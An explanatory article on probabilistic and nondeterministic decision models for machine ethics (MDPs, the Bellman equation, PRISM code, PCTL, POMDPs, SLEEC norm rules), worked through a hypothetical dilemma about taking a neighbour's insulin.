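# Probabilistic and nondeterministic models for ethical decision making by machines

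## The parts of the model: choice, chance and reward

Probabilistic and nondeterministic models for ethical decision making describe mathematically how a machine can choose between courses of action whose results are uncertain and morally unequal. For example, a household robot that finds its owner lying on the kitchen floor can call an ambulance at once or first ask whether anything is wrong. Either option may turn out badly, and some bad results are much worse than others. A model leaves the choice between the options open, assigns probabilities to the results of each, and gives the results numbers or labels that represent their moral importance. Software can then calculate which course of action does best by a given standard, or whether any course of action could bring about a forbidden result with more than a given probability.

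Most of the people who build such models work in machine ethics, a field that tries to put ethical considerations into the decisions machines make. Their standard tool is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a decision problem by its possible situations, the actions available, the probability of each result of an action, and a number for how good or bad each step is. MDPs have no moral content of their own. *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) lists search and rescue, space exploration and autonomous driving among their uses. An MDP models an ethical problem only through what its author counts as a situation, an action, and a good or bad result.

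### The insulin case

In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) work through a dilemma small enough to calculate by hand. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs more to stay alive. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. His regular delivery arrives in two hours. At the start of each hour, he can either wait or take Carla's insulin.

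| Action | Result | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait one hour | Hal dies | 0.6 | −10 |
| Wait one hour | Hal lives and faces the choice again | 0.4 | 0 |
| Take the insulin | Both live | 0.6 | 0 |
| Take the insulin | Only Hal dies, because the supply is too small | 0.15 | −10 |
| Take the insulin | Only Carla dies, for lack of her insulin | 0.15 | −10 |
| Take the insulin | Both die | 0.1 | −20 |

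Each death counts as −10, and nothing further happens once Hal has taken the insulin. The probabilities are assumed for the example and are not medical estimates.

### The tuple

Kolker and colleagues write an MDP with a fixed end as a tuple (an ordered list) of five parts, $\langle S, A, P, R, H \rangle$:

- $S$ is a finite set of states. The insulin case has six: Hal alive without insulin, Hal dead from waiting, and the four results of taking Carla's supply.
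- $A$ is a finite set of actions, here waiting and taking.
- $P(s,a,s')$ is the transition function, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For any state and action these probabilities add up to 1.
- $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that transition. Negative rewards are costs or harms.
- $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps before the problem ends. Here it is 2.

Notation varies slightly. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) define the reward by the state and action alone, as $R(s,a)$, and point out that a reward that also depends on the next state can always be reduced to this form by averaging over the next states. In the insulin case, the average reward is −6 for waiting an hour and −5 for taking the insulin. Averaging leaves expected values unchanged, but it removes the difference between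 a certain loss of 5 and a gamble that usually harms nobody but kills two people one time in ten, which matters on some ethical views.

The "Markov" in the name means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. In the model, Hal's second hour without insulin is therefore exactly as dangerous as his first, which is unrealistic. A modeller can fix this by splitting the first state in two, "alive, no hours missed" and "alive, one hour missed", and giving each its own risk of death. Moral facts about the past need the same treatment. If it matters that Hal once promised Carla never to enter her house, the promise has to be part of the state for the model to account for it. Such additions make an MDP harder to solve, because the computation required grows steeply with the number of states and actions. Researchers call this the curse of dimensionality.

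### Choice without chance, and chance without choice

A choice is nondeterministic, in the narrow sense used here, when the model lists several options and gives no probabilities for them. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a set of lectures by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, introduces the MDP through two simpler models, and the insulin case shows what each of them lacks.

A transition system has states and arrows, and an arrow means only that one state can follow another. In the insulin case, the arrows show that Hal can die whether he waits or takes the insulin, and that Carla can die only if he takes it. This is enough to apply a rule such as "do nothing that could kill Carla", but not to compare Hal's 0.6 chance of dying during an hour's wait with his 0.25 chance of dying after the theft, because the arrows don't include probabilities.

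A Markov chain has the opposite defect, because every state has a probability for each possible next state and there are no choices. Modelling the insulin case this way would require a probability that Hal takes the insulin, say 0.3. The model would then forecast how often people in Hal's position end up killing their neighbours, but it would not help Hal decide, because it would already contain a guess at his decision.

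In each state of an MDP there is a nondeterministic choice between actions, and each action has its own probability distribution over next states. In one of the lecture examples, a process has a message to send. It can wait or send, and sending succeeds with probability 0.99 and fails with probability 0.01. The model includes probabilities for the channel's behaviour but not for the choice between waiting and sending.

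Kwiatkowska and colleagues give three reasons from computer engineering for leaving a choice without a probability: nobody knows in what order parallel components will run, what an attacker will do, or what value some parameter will have. For a machine that acts, a more direct reason is that the choice belongs to the machine. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, a later survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), uses nondeterminism for the choices of a robot's or vehicle's controller, and probability for everything uncertain around it, such as people nearby, noisy sensors and faulty hardware. An open choice may also belong to another agent or to an imagined worst-case opponent, so a modeller has to decide who makes each choice.

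### Policies, histories and expected value

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state. Once a policy is fixed, only chance remains, and the MDP behaves like a Markov chain. Without a policy, many natural questions have no answer. For example, the model alone doesn't determine Carla's probability of dying, which is 0 if Hal waits throughout and 0.25 if he takes the insulin at once.

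A policy can depend only on the present state or also on what has happened so far, and it can specify a single action or select one of several at random. Kolker and colleagues let the policy depend on the state and the time. They rule out random selection, partly for simplicity and partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. The second reason is disputable, since a lottery is a familiar way of being fair to people with equal claims. Without random selection, Hal has three policies: take the insulin at once, wait an hour and then take it, or wait throughout.

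A history is one complete course of events, a sequence of states and actions up to the end of the problem. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Waiting throughout can produce three histories. Hal dies in the first hour (0.6), or he survives the first and dies in the second (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24), or he survives both (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The expected value of a policy is the average total reward of its histories, weighted by their probabilities. For the three policies the sums are:

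- Take at once: 0.6(0) + 0.15(−10) + 0.15(−10) + 0.1(−20) = −5.
- Wait an hour, then take: 0.6(−10) + 0.4(−5) = −8.
- Wait throughout: 0.6(−10) + 0.24(−10) + 0.16(0) = −8.4.

| Policy | Expected value | Probability that Hal dies | Probability that Carla dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take at once | −5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Wait an hour, then take | −8 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Wait throughout | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0 |

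Since a death counts as −10, an expected value of −5 means half a death on average. By this measure, the middle policy is nearly as bad as never acting, because Hal has already run most of his risk by the time he decides. The last two columns show each person's risk separately. From the bottom row to the top, Hal's risk falls by 0.59 and Carla's rises by 0.25. By expected value, this is simply an improvement, and the result would be the same if the two people changed places. Carla might disagree, since she had no part in Hal's misfortune and no say in his decision.

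### The Bellman equation

Three policies are easy to list. In general, an MDP with ten states, two actions and ten time steps has $2^{100}$ policies of the kind that depend on state and time, far too many to try one by one. The way round this is an equation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. In words: the value of a state is the value of the best action available there, and the value of an action is the average, over its possible results, of the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows. In symbols, with $t$ for the number of steps already gone,

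$$V^*(s,t) = \max_{a \in A} \sum_{s' \in S} P(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s') + V^*(s',t+1)\big],$$

where $V^*(s,H) = 0$, because no rewards come after the end.

The calculation works backwards from the horizon. If Hal is alive with one hour remaining, waiting is worth −6 and taking the insulin is worth −5, so the best he can do is −5. At the start, taking the insulin is worth −5 and waiting is worth 0.6(−10 + 0) + 0.4(0 − 5) = −8, because if he survives the hour he will then do the best thing available. The optimal policy is therefore to take the insulin immediately. The −5 from the last hour summarizes everything that could happen from then on, so there is no need to list the policies. Replacing the maximum in the same equation with the action of a fixed policy gives the value of that policy, which for waiting throughout is again −8.4.

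Looking ahead can reverse a decision. If the hourly risk of death were 0.4 instead of 0.6, with everything else unchanged, waiting would have an expected reward of −4 over a single hour, and taking the insulin would have −5. A machine that compares only the next step will therefore wait, and if Hal is alive an hour later, it will make the same comparison and wait again. But two hours of waiting have an expected reward of −4 + 0.6(−4) = −6.4, which is worse than −5, so a machine that looks two hours ahead will take the insulin at the start. Nashed and colleagues call decision making that considers only the next step myopic. Kolker and colleagues complain that most existing systems in machine ethics work this way, picking whichever action looks best immediately.

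Some problems have no natural end, and for these the usual equation has a discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1. In the version that Nashed and colleagues give, with $T$ for the transition function,

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A} \Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

Discounting multiplies a reward by $\gamma$ for each step into the future, which keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. This is mostly a convenience in engineering problems, but in ethical ones it is also a moral judgement. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a death that counts as −10 in Hal's first hour would count as −9 in his second. Problems with a fixed horizon don't need discounting, and the insulin case doesn't use it.

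Several standard methods solve the equation. Value iteration starts from a guess at the values and applies the equation repeatedly until they stop changing. Policy iteration starts from a policy, calculates its value, improves it wherever another action would do better, and repeats. Both need the probabilities and rewards in advance. When these are unknown, a machine can use reinforcement learning to estimate good behaviour by acting and observing the rewards it gets.

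The equation finds the best policy on the assumption that a policy's worth is the expected sum of the rewards along the way. Whether moral worth adds up this way is an ethical question that an algorithm can't settle.

### Moral theories and explicit ethical agents

Counting each death as −10 and choosing the action with the highest expected value follows a simple version of utilitarianism, which judges actions by the total welfare they produce. Deontology instead judges actions by duties and prohibitions, and virtue ethics by the character they express.

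Kolker and colleagues compare the utilitarian calculation with an absolute rule that forbids any chance of breaking the law. Under that rule, the only acceptable policy is to wait throughout, which has the lowest expected value of the three policies. Both approaches use the same states, actions and probabilities, and only the evaluation differs. This separation is a large part of the appeal of MDPs for machine ethics, because people who disagree about right and wrong can still agree on what might happen and how likely it is. Virtue ethics is harder to accommodate, because the same theft could come from desperation or from contempt for Carla without changing the table of outcomes.

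The philosopher James Moor's classification of ethical agents helps in judging how much of an ethical agent a machine would be if it solved such a model and acted on the answer. Moor explains the classification in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). Ethical impact agents are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, and even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, like a cash machine that must pay out the right amount. Explicit ethical agents can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what should be done. Full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommends the explicit ethical agent as the target for research.

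A machine that solves the insulin MDP meets part of that description. It represents moral worth as a quantity in its calculation, and changing the number assigned to Carla's death could change what it does. It doesn't meet the rest, because a human identified the ethical information and wrote down the states, the probabilities and the −10. Moor allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree, and machines of this kind fall somewhere between the two.

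### Where the approach came from

The MDP began in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run factories, stocks and services. In *A Markovian Decision Process*, Bellman (1957) had in mind a machine that produces items and slowly becomes less reliable. The state is the number of items produced since the operator last examined each possible source of trouble. At every stage the operator can inspect, replace parts, or carry on until a defective item appears, and the aim is the lowest expected cost per item. Apart from what is at stake, this is much like Hal's choice between acting now, with a known loss, and waiting, with the risk of something worse.

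In an early commercial application, Howard used a model with about 50 states to decide which customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck should receive catalogues (Howard 2002, recollections first published in 1978). The reward was the profit from each seasonal transition less the cost of the catalogues. Because a mailing also affected what customers did in later seasons, the policy with the highest immediate return was not the best one. Howard puts the predicted gain at a few percent of profit, or several million dollars a year. Value iteration was slow on the vacuum-tube computers of the time, but the project was still workable. Howard suspected there was a more direct way to find the best policy, and looking for it led him to policy iteration.

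Computer scientists came to the same model because they wanted to know whether a randomised protocol would work whatever its scheduler or an attacker did. The open choices in the model therefore represented behaviour the protocol had to withstand. The vocabulary still reflects this, since Kwiatkowska and colleagues call a policy an "adversary" in their lectures. The algorithm they teach for checking an MDP against PCTL, a language for stating bounds on the probability of events, dates from 1995. By their 2022 survey, the same techniques were also used to construct policies for robots, so the open choices could represent the machine's own decisions.

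Machine ethics took up the MDP later. Gips (1991), in *Towards the Ethical Robot*, had already asked how free-ranging robots ought to behave and what their top-level instructions should look like. One of the first answers to use an MDP was the Utilibot, a household robot that Cloos (2005) designed in *The Utilibot Project* but did not build. It would monitor its owner's vital signs while it mopped floors and made tea. Its utilities ran from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs, and policy iteration would find the course of action with the highest expected utility. Cloos added the MDP because a simpler decision network could handle only one-shot choices. He also answered the objection that utilitarianism demands the impossible because nobody can know beforehand what an action will cause. He argued that utility is the criterion of a right action, but a robot can decide by a separate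 procedure, maximising *expected* utility.

Abel and colleagues made a more general case eleven years later. Earlier systems mostly reasoned from rules written in advance and could not handle situations outside those rules. Abel and colleagues proposed treating the correct ethical standard as a hidden fact about the world, which a machine can learn about by observing and asking. Their model is a partially observable MDP, in which the machine cannot see the full state. They tried it on two toy problems, the simpler of which, Cake or Death, comes from Stuart Armstrong. In it, a machine assigns equal probability to two possibilities, that baking cakes is ethical and that killing people is ethical. Baking a cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people is worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong action is worth 0. Baking straight away has an expected value of 0.5, and killing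 straight away has an expected value of 1.5. Asking first, without a penalty, and then acting on the answer has an expected value of 2, so the optimal policy is to ask. If the machine had nobody to ask, it would kill, because that has the higher expected value of the two remaining options.

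## Writing an ethical problem as a model

To turn a described situation into an MDP, a modeller chooses the states, lists the actions, assigns the probabilities and marks what matters morally. Each step can change the answer. The insulin case illustrates this because Kolker and colleagues built two versions of it, the small one and a larger one for their experiments. In the larger version, Hal's delivery is 200 minutes away, he risks arrest on the way to Carla's house, and he can leave money for what he takes.

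A fact, such as a promise Hal once made to Carla, can matter morally in the model only if the state includes it. The small version omits money because it makes no difference to who lives. The larger version includes it because one of the moral theories being tested permits theft with compensation.

A machine is also limited to the actions listed in its model. For example, Hal can't ask Carla for help or call an ambulance in either version.

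Each probability in the model applies to one time step, so keeping the same probability while changing the step's length changes the problem. In the small version, Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour without insulin. In the larger version, he has the same chance of dying in each ten-minute step. His chance of surviving an hour without insulin is therefore 0.4 in the small version but about 0.004 ($0.4^6$) in the larger one.

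A model can represent moral importance with rewards, which add up, or with labels, which record whether something is true of a state. Calculating an expected value requires rewards, but a label is enough for a rule such as "never steal".

### The insulin case as a program

PRISM is probably the most widely used program for probabilistic model checking, and it has its own small language for writing models. The insulin case fits into about twenty lines:

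```
mdp

const double risk = 0.6;

module hal
  hour : [0..2] init 0;
  fate : [0..5] init 0;

  [wait] fate=0 & hour<2 -> risk:(fate'=1) + 1-risk:(hour'=hour+1);
  [take] fate=0 & hour<2 -> 0.6:(fate'=2) + 0.15:(fate'=3)
                          + 0.15:(fate'=4) + 0.1:(fate'=5);
  []     fate>0 | hour=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "hal_dead"   = fate=1 | fate=3 | fate=5;
label "carla_dead" = fate=4 | fate=5;
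label "theft"      = fate>=2;

rewards "deaths"
  [wait] true : risk;
  [take] true : 0.5;
endrewards
```

- `mdp` is the type of model.
- `const double risk` gives a name to Hal's hourly risk of death, so that a user can change it in one place.
- `module` and `endmodule` enclose the variables and the commands that change them.
- `hour` counts the hours gone, and `init 0` is its starting value.
- `fate` is 0 while Hal is alive without insulin, 1 if he has died waiting, 2 if both live after the theft, 3 if only Hal has died, 4 if only Carla has, and 5 if both have.
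- The `wait` command has a condition before the arrow and the possible results after it. If Hal is alive without insulin and there is time left, he dies with probability `risk`, and otherwise the clock moves on by an hour. The prime in `fate'` marks a new value, and a variable that a result doesn't mention stays as it was.
- The `take` command has the same condition and the four results of the theft.
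- The command with empty brackets leaves everything unchanged once the case is over.
- The `label` lines name the sets of states in which Hal is dead, Carla is dead, or Hal has taken the insulin.
- The `rewards` block adds up expected deaths. PRISM attaches a reward to a state or to an action in a state, and not to a particular result, so the block uses the averages: 0.6 deaths for an hour's wait and 0.5 for the theft.

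The block counts deaths as positive numbers because Kwiatkowska and colleagues define rewards as zero or more, so the best policy has the smallest total. Taking the insulin at once gives 0.5 and waiting throughout gives 0.84, which are the earlier values of −5 and −8.4 divided by −10.

### Who settles each choice

The commands `wait` and `take` have the same condition, and the program doesn't specify a probability for either. This overlap makes the choice between them nondeterministic. If the first line were `dtmc`, the keyword for a Markov chain, PRISM would give the two commands equal probability and display a warning, because such an overlap in a Markov chain is often a mistake. Hal would then choose at random every hour, and the expected number of deaths would be 0.66.

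When a model leaves a choice open, software can either look for one policy that meets a requirement (synthesis) or check whether every policy meets it (verification). Suppose Carla's probability of dying must be at most 0.1. Synthesis succeeds because Hal can wait throughout, but verification fails because he can also take the insulin at once, which makes that probability 0.25. Synthesis is enough if Hal is a machine that will follow the policy its designers give it, but if he is a stranger whose behaviour nobody controls, only successful verification guarantees that the requirement is met.

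Choices may also belong to different people. Suppose Hal can knock on Carla's door and ask her to share. If she shares, both live with probability 0.9, only Hal dies with probability 0.05, and only Carla dies with probability 0.05. If she refuses, she bolts the door and Hal can only wait. Stealing without asking still costs 0.5 expected deaths. Hal's best action now depends on who settles Carla's answer:

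| Who settles Carla's answer | Her answer | Expected deaths if Hal asks | Hal's best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same policy that settles Hal's actions | Share | 0.1 | Ask |
| A worst-case opponent | Refuse | 0.84 | Take at once |
| Carla, minimising her own risk | Refuse | 0.84 | Take at once |
| Carla, minimising total deaths | Share | 0.1 | Ask |

Modellers can easily make the mistake in the top row. In an MDP, one policy settles every open choice, so if a modeller writes Carla's answer as two more overlapping commands and looks for the fewest deaths, the policy will always choose the answer that minimises them. If the modeller makes her answer random instead, asking is better as long as she refuses with a probability below about 0.54.

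To give Carla a policy of her own, the modeller needs a stochastic game. In a turn-based game, each state is assigned to one player, who chooses the action there, and the next state is determined by chance, as in an MDP. In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, a human operator steers a robot east or west, and the robot then picks its own speed. A typical property is that the operator can get the robot to its target without a crash with probability at least 0.6, whatever the robot does. Such a guarantee treats the other player as an opponent with exactly opposite aims. When each player has separate aims, the modeller looks for an equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

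In this example, assuming the worst about other people makes Hal burgle a neighbour who might have shared. It also leaves Carla worse off in the third row, where she refuses in order to avoid a risk of 0.05, Hal foresees this and doesn't ask, and she ends up with a risk of 0.25. If she couldn't bolt the door and knew that Hal would steal after a refusal, the same self-interest would lead her to share.

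### Choosing without probabilities

A model can compare plans without probabilities when nobody knows how likely other agents are to act in a given way, as in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (Grandi, Lorini and Parker, 2023). The agents in this model share a set of values ranked by priority. The values are written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about sequences of events, such as "this is always true" or "this is eventually true". The effects of actions are certain, so an agent is uncertain only about what the others will do. An optimistic agent judges a plan by the best sequence of events it could lead to, and a pessimistic agent by the worst.

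The pessimistic and optimistic rules can both fail to choose between plans. In one example, a childcare robot shares out toys between two children, Adam and Beth. Each child should get a toy, nobody should take a toy from someone else, and the children should end up with equal numbers. A pessimistic robot rates all its plans as equally bad, because Adam might block every move it makes while Beth breaks as many of these values as she can. An optimistic agent can't decide whether to empty a bin that several agents could empty. Somebody else might empty it, so the best case is the same whether or not this agent does.

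Grandi and colleagues therefore introduce a notion of blame. An agent is open to blame for the violation of a value if it could have prevented the violation, given what the other agents did, or if its own plan made the violation certain. The agent is open to blame for leaving the bin full but not for emptying it, so it has a reason to empty it. They do not define a complete ranking of plans by blame.

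These rules take account of which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are, as the insulin case shows. Chance plays the part of the other agent, and the values are that Hal lives, that Carla lives and, with lower priority, that nobody steals. In the best case everyone survives under either action, but only waiting avoids theft. In the worst case one person dies if Hal waits and two die if he steals. Waiting exposes Hal to blame only for failing to save himself, while stealing exposes him to blame for both deaths and the theft. All three rules therefore favour waiting, even though Hal dies with probability 0.84 if he waits throughout. They would still favour it if that probability were 0.999.

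### Hidden facts and the trolley problem

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), part of the state is hidden from the machine. The hidden part can be the correct ethical standard, as in the model by Abel and colleagues, or an ordinary fact. Several states may produce the same observation, and the policy has to choose actions based on the observations and actions so far. In practice the machine keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state it might be in. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe a robot that can't tell two squares of a grid apart. If it always makes the same move when it sees that observation, it has no chance of reaching its goal without crossing a hazard, but going east twice and then south gives it some chance, because the two moves east make it more likely to be in the right square. Hidden states make calculation much harder. For properties without a time limit, no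 algorithm can solve every case, so the software returns upper and lower bounds.

A hidden fact can also change a moral verdict. Suppose there is an even chance that Carla keeps a spare supply. If she does, the theft can't hurt her, and if she doesn't, it kills her with probability 0.5. Her average risk is 0.25, as in the original table. A rule that nobody may impose a risk above 0.3 on a neighbour would therefore permit the theft, even though there is an even chance that her actual risk is 0.5. If the model includes the hidden fact, the modeller can add an action for looking in Carla's fridge first.

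Driverless cars are the most familiar example of this difficulty. Much of the debate about them uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that such cases misdescribe how a car decides. The bystander makes a single decision and knows what each option will do, whereas a car makes a long series of decisions based on sensor readings that are incomplete and slightly out of date. Roff expects the car's software to use something like a POMDP. A car that learns from experience would also need hundreds or thousands of practice runs at trolley-like crashes, with the right answer specified in advance, and people disagree about what that answer is. Roff thinks the debate should focus on the objectives that engineers give the car and how they trade one objective against another.

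Patrick Lin, whom Roff quotes, defends the trolley problem as a way to isolate the questions of whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Roff's description of the car is more accurate than the trolley problem, but Lin's questions still apply when the model changes. Hal's problem is sequential and uncertain, and it still matters whether killing Carla by theft is worse than letting himself die. For a car, the same questions arise in the objective, for example in how to weigh a small risk to a pedestrian against a small risk to a passenger.

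### Collecting norms from people

Hal's states and actions come from a philosopher's example. For a real machine, somebody has to find out which facts matter to the people around it. One method produces SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with ALMI, a prototype home robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. ALMI helps its user cook pasta and can call for help after a fall or a fire.

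Developers first list what the robot can detect and do. Ethicists, lawyers, regulators, users and others then identify relevant principles, such as respect for autonomy, and find something concrete to stand in for each one. For autonomy, this is whether the user assents to a call for help. The group then writes rules with a trigger, a response and, where necessary, exceptions that begin with "unless":

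| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is meal time | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is occupied, remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | Someone is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the user doesn't assent, don't call for the next few minutes |

R2 and R3 conflict, although each rule looks sensible. If the user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm goes off shortly afterwards, R2 requires a call that R3 still forbids. Calinescu and colleagues suggest cutting the ban to one minute, so that it always ends before the deadline in R2. R3 has a worse defect, which is that an unconscious person can't assent, so the robot is forbidden to call an ambulance for the user who needs it most. Applying the ban only if the user is responsive fixes this, but the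 robot then needs a new ability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply.

Software can find both kinds of defect. One tool translates the rules into a formal language with a discrete clock and checks for pairs that no robot could always obey together. A second tool, described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), translates the whole set into logic and checks which situations are possible under it. It also finds redundant rules. A rule is redundant if no situation breaks it while satisfying all the others. For example, a rule to call within five minutes of a smoke alarm would be redundant beside R2. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) recommends dealing with redundancies last, because they do the least harm and fixing a conflict can change them.

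These checks have limits. The software can find that R3 abandons unconscious people only if somebody has already written down that the robot must be able to help them. People without technical training also struggle with the counterexamples it produces, so *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to explain rule problems. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no settled test for when a set of rules is complete, and that the people involved may never agree on one. They count cancelling the robot as a good result in that case.

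"Unless" also needs care. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, work through a rule for a robot in a nursing home. When the user asks, the robot opens the curtains, unless the user is undressed, in which case it refuses and explains why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them. People tend to hear "A unless B" as "A if and only if not B". Troquard and colleagues argue that it means only "if not B, then A", and that what happens under B has to come from the words after "in which case". Write $a$ for the request, $d$ for dressed and $h$ for highly distressed, and let $o$, $n$ and $s$ be the obligations to open the curtains, not to open them, and to give the explanation. The rule becomes

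$$(a \land d \to o) \land (a \land \lnot d \land \lnot h \to n \land s) \land (a \land \lnot d \land h \to o).$$

SLEEC rules contain no probabilities, but they are a useful guide to what an MDP of the same robot should contain. The state must include every condition that follows "unless" and a timer for every deadline, because an MDP has no other memory. The rules can also work without an MDP, since *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) enforces them while the system runs.

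### Degrees and probabilities

Whether someone is "undressed" or "highly distressed" can be a matter of degree. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) therefore use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. In their version of the curtain rule, the user scores how much each kind of clothing counts towards being dressed: 1 for a dress, 0.8 for sleepwear, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.4 for a shirt and 0.1 for socks. The scores are added together, though a second pair of socks adds nothing. The user also sets a threshold, here 0.8. A shirt and trousers add up to 0.9, so someone wearing both counts as dressed.

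These numbers lie between 0 and 1, but they aren't probabilities. In winter the user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, yet a sundress counts as being fully dressed and socks hardly count at all. A better camera could remove the robot's doubt about what the user is wearing, but it couldn't settle whether a shirt alone is enough, because that depends on what the user means by "dressed".

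Assadi and Inverardi go further and argue that ethical rules are generally a matter of possibility rather than probability. This is plausible for vague words but not for risks. Hal's death is a well-defined outcome, and he needs to know how likely it is. One model can use both kinds of number, with probabilities on the transitions and degrees in the labels. For example, the label "dressed" could apply to every state in which the clothes score at least 0.8.

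### Where the numbers come from

A natural objection to all of these models is that the numbers are guesses. A calculation that uses Hal's made-up 0.6 is no more reliable than that guess. How much this matters depends on whether a different guess would change the decision. If $p$ is the hourly risk of death, waiting throughout leads to $1-(1-p)^2$ expected deaths. Taking the insulin at once leads to 0.5 expected deaths whatever $p$ is, and waiting an hour before taking it always leads to more.

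| Hourly risk $p$ | Deaths if Hal waits throughout | Deaths if he takes at once | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.5 | Take |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.5 | Take |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.5 | Take |
| 0.29 | 0.496 | 0.5 | Wait |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.5 | Wait |

The better action changes at $p = 1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.293. Hal therefore only needs to know whether his risk is above or below 29 per cent an hour, which a doctor may well be able to tell him. The figures for the theft don't need to be exact either. With the hourly risk at 0.6, taking the insulin at once stays best until its expected deaths rise from 0.5 to 0.84.

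This is sensitivity analysis, which means varying an input to see when the answer changes. In PRISM, a user can leave `risk` undefined and run the model over a range of values. Parametric model checking goes further and returns a formula like the one above.

If the doctor can say only that the risk is between 0.2 and 0.4, the modeller can write that range into the program instead of a single number. The result is an interval MDP, which modellers usually analyse by looking for guarantees that hold for every probability in the range. The worst case for waiting is now 0.64 expected deaths, so Hal should steal. Suppose the modeller then admits to being unsure about the theft too, and puts its expected deaths between 0.4 and 0.7. The worst case for stealing is now 0.7, so Hal should wait. Nobody has learned anything new about Hal or Carla, but worst-case analysis makes an option look worse simply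 because the modeller has been more candid about it.

Using ranges for the probabilities also doesn't change the model's structure. Hal should wait if the risk is 0.2 in both hours. If it rises to 0.5 in the second hour, waiting through both hours leads to 0.6 expected deaths and he should steal at once, but a program with a single `risk` for both hours can't represent this change. A missing action is even harder to notice. Asking Carla can bring the expected deaths down to 0.1, but changing the probabilities in the original table would not have revealed that option. Someone has to re-examine the situation itself to find such an omission, and a user or a nurse may notice it before the modeller does.

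## Checking a model with probabilistic model checking

A simulation of the insulin case would run it a few thousand times and estimate how often Hal dies. A probabilistic model checker calculates that probability from all the histories the model allows, including very rare ones. This is useful when a designer wants to keep the probability of some harm below one in a million, because a few thousand simulated runs would probably never produce it.

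### Stating a question in PCTL

The user has to put the question in a formal language, and for MDPs this is often PCTL. A PCTL property places a statement about the course of events inside a probability operator, written P. For example, $\mathrm{P}_{\le 0.01}[\mathrm{F}\,\mathit{harm}]$ means that the probability of ever reaching a state labelled "harm" is at most 0.01. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, define the operators that can go inside the brackets:

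- $\mathrm{X}\,a$: $a$ is true in the next state.
- $\mathrm{F}\,a$: $a$ becomes true at some point.
- $\mathrm{G}\,a$: $a$ is true now and stays true.
- $a\,\mathrm{U}\,b$: $b$ becomes true at some point, and $a$ is true until then.
- $\mathrm{F}^{\le k}\,a$: $a$ becomes true within $k$ steps. G and U have versions with a limit as well.

In an MDP, these probabilities depend on the policy, and a PCTL property is true only if its bound holds under every policy. A claim and its apparent opposite can therefore both be false. The claim that Hal survives with probability at least 0.7 is false because he might wait throughout, and the claim that he survives with probability below 0.7 is false because he might take the insulin at once. The second result shows that at least one policy gives him a chance of 0.7 or better.

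Because of this, users often leave out the bound and ask for two numbers, the lowest and the highest probability that any policy can produce. PRISM writes these questions as $\mathrm{P}_{\min=?}$ and $\mathrm{P}_{\max=?}$. With the labels from the insulin program, the answers are:

| Property | Meaning | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{G}\,\lnot\mathit{hal\_dead}$ | Hal survives | 0.16 | 0.75 |
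| $\mathrm{G}\,\lnot\mathit{carla\_dead}$ | Carla survives | 0.75 | 1 |
| $\mathrm{G}\,\lnot(\mathit{hal\_dead} \lor \mathit{carla\_dead})$ | Both survive | 0.16 | 0.6 |
| $\mathrm{F}^{\le 1}\,\mathit{hal\_dead}$ | Hal dies in the first step | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| $\lnot\mathit{theft}\ \mathrm{U}\ (\mathit{hour}=2)$ | Hal lives until the delivery without stealing | 0 | 0.16 |

Hal's chance of survival is 0.75 if he takes the insulin at once, 0.30 if he waits an hour first and 0.16 if he only waits. The chance that both live is highest, at 0.6, if he takes the insulin at once. Waiting an hour first reduces it to 0.24.

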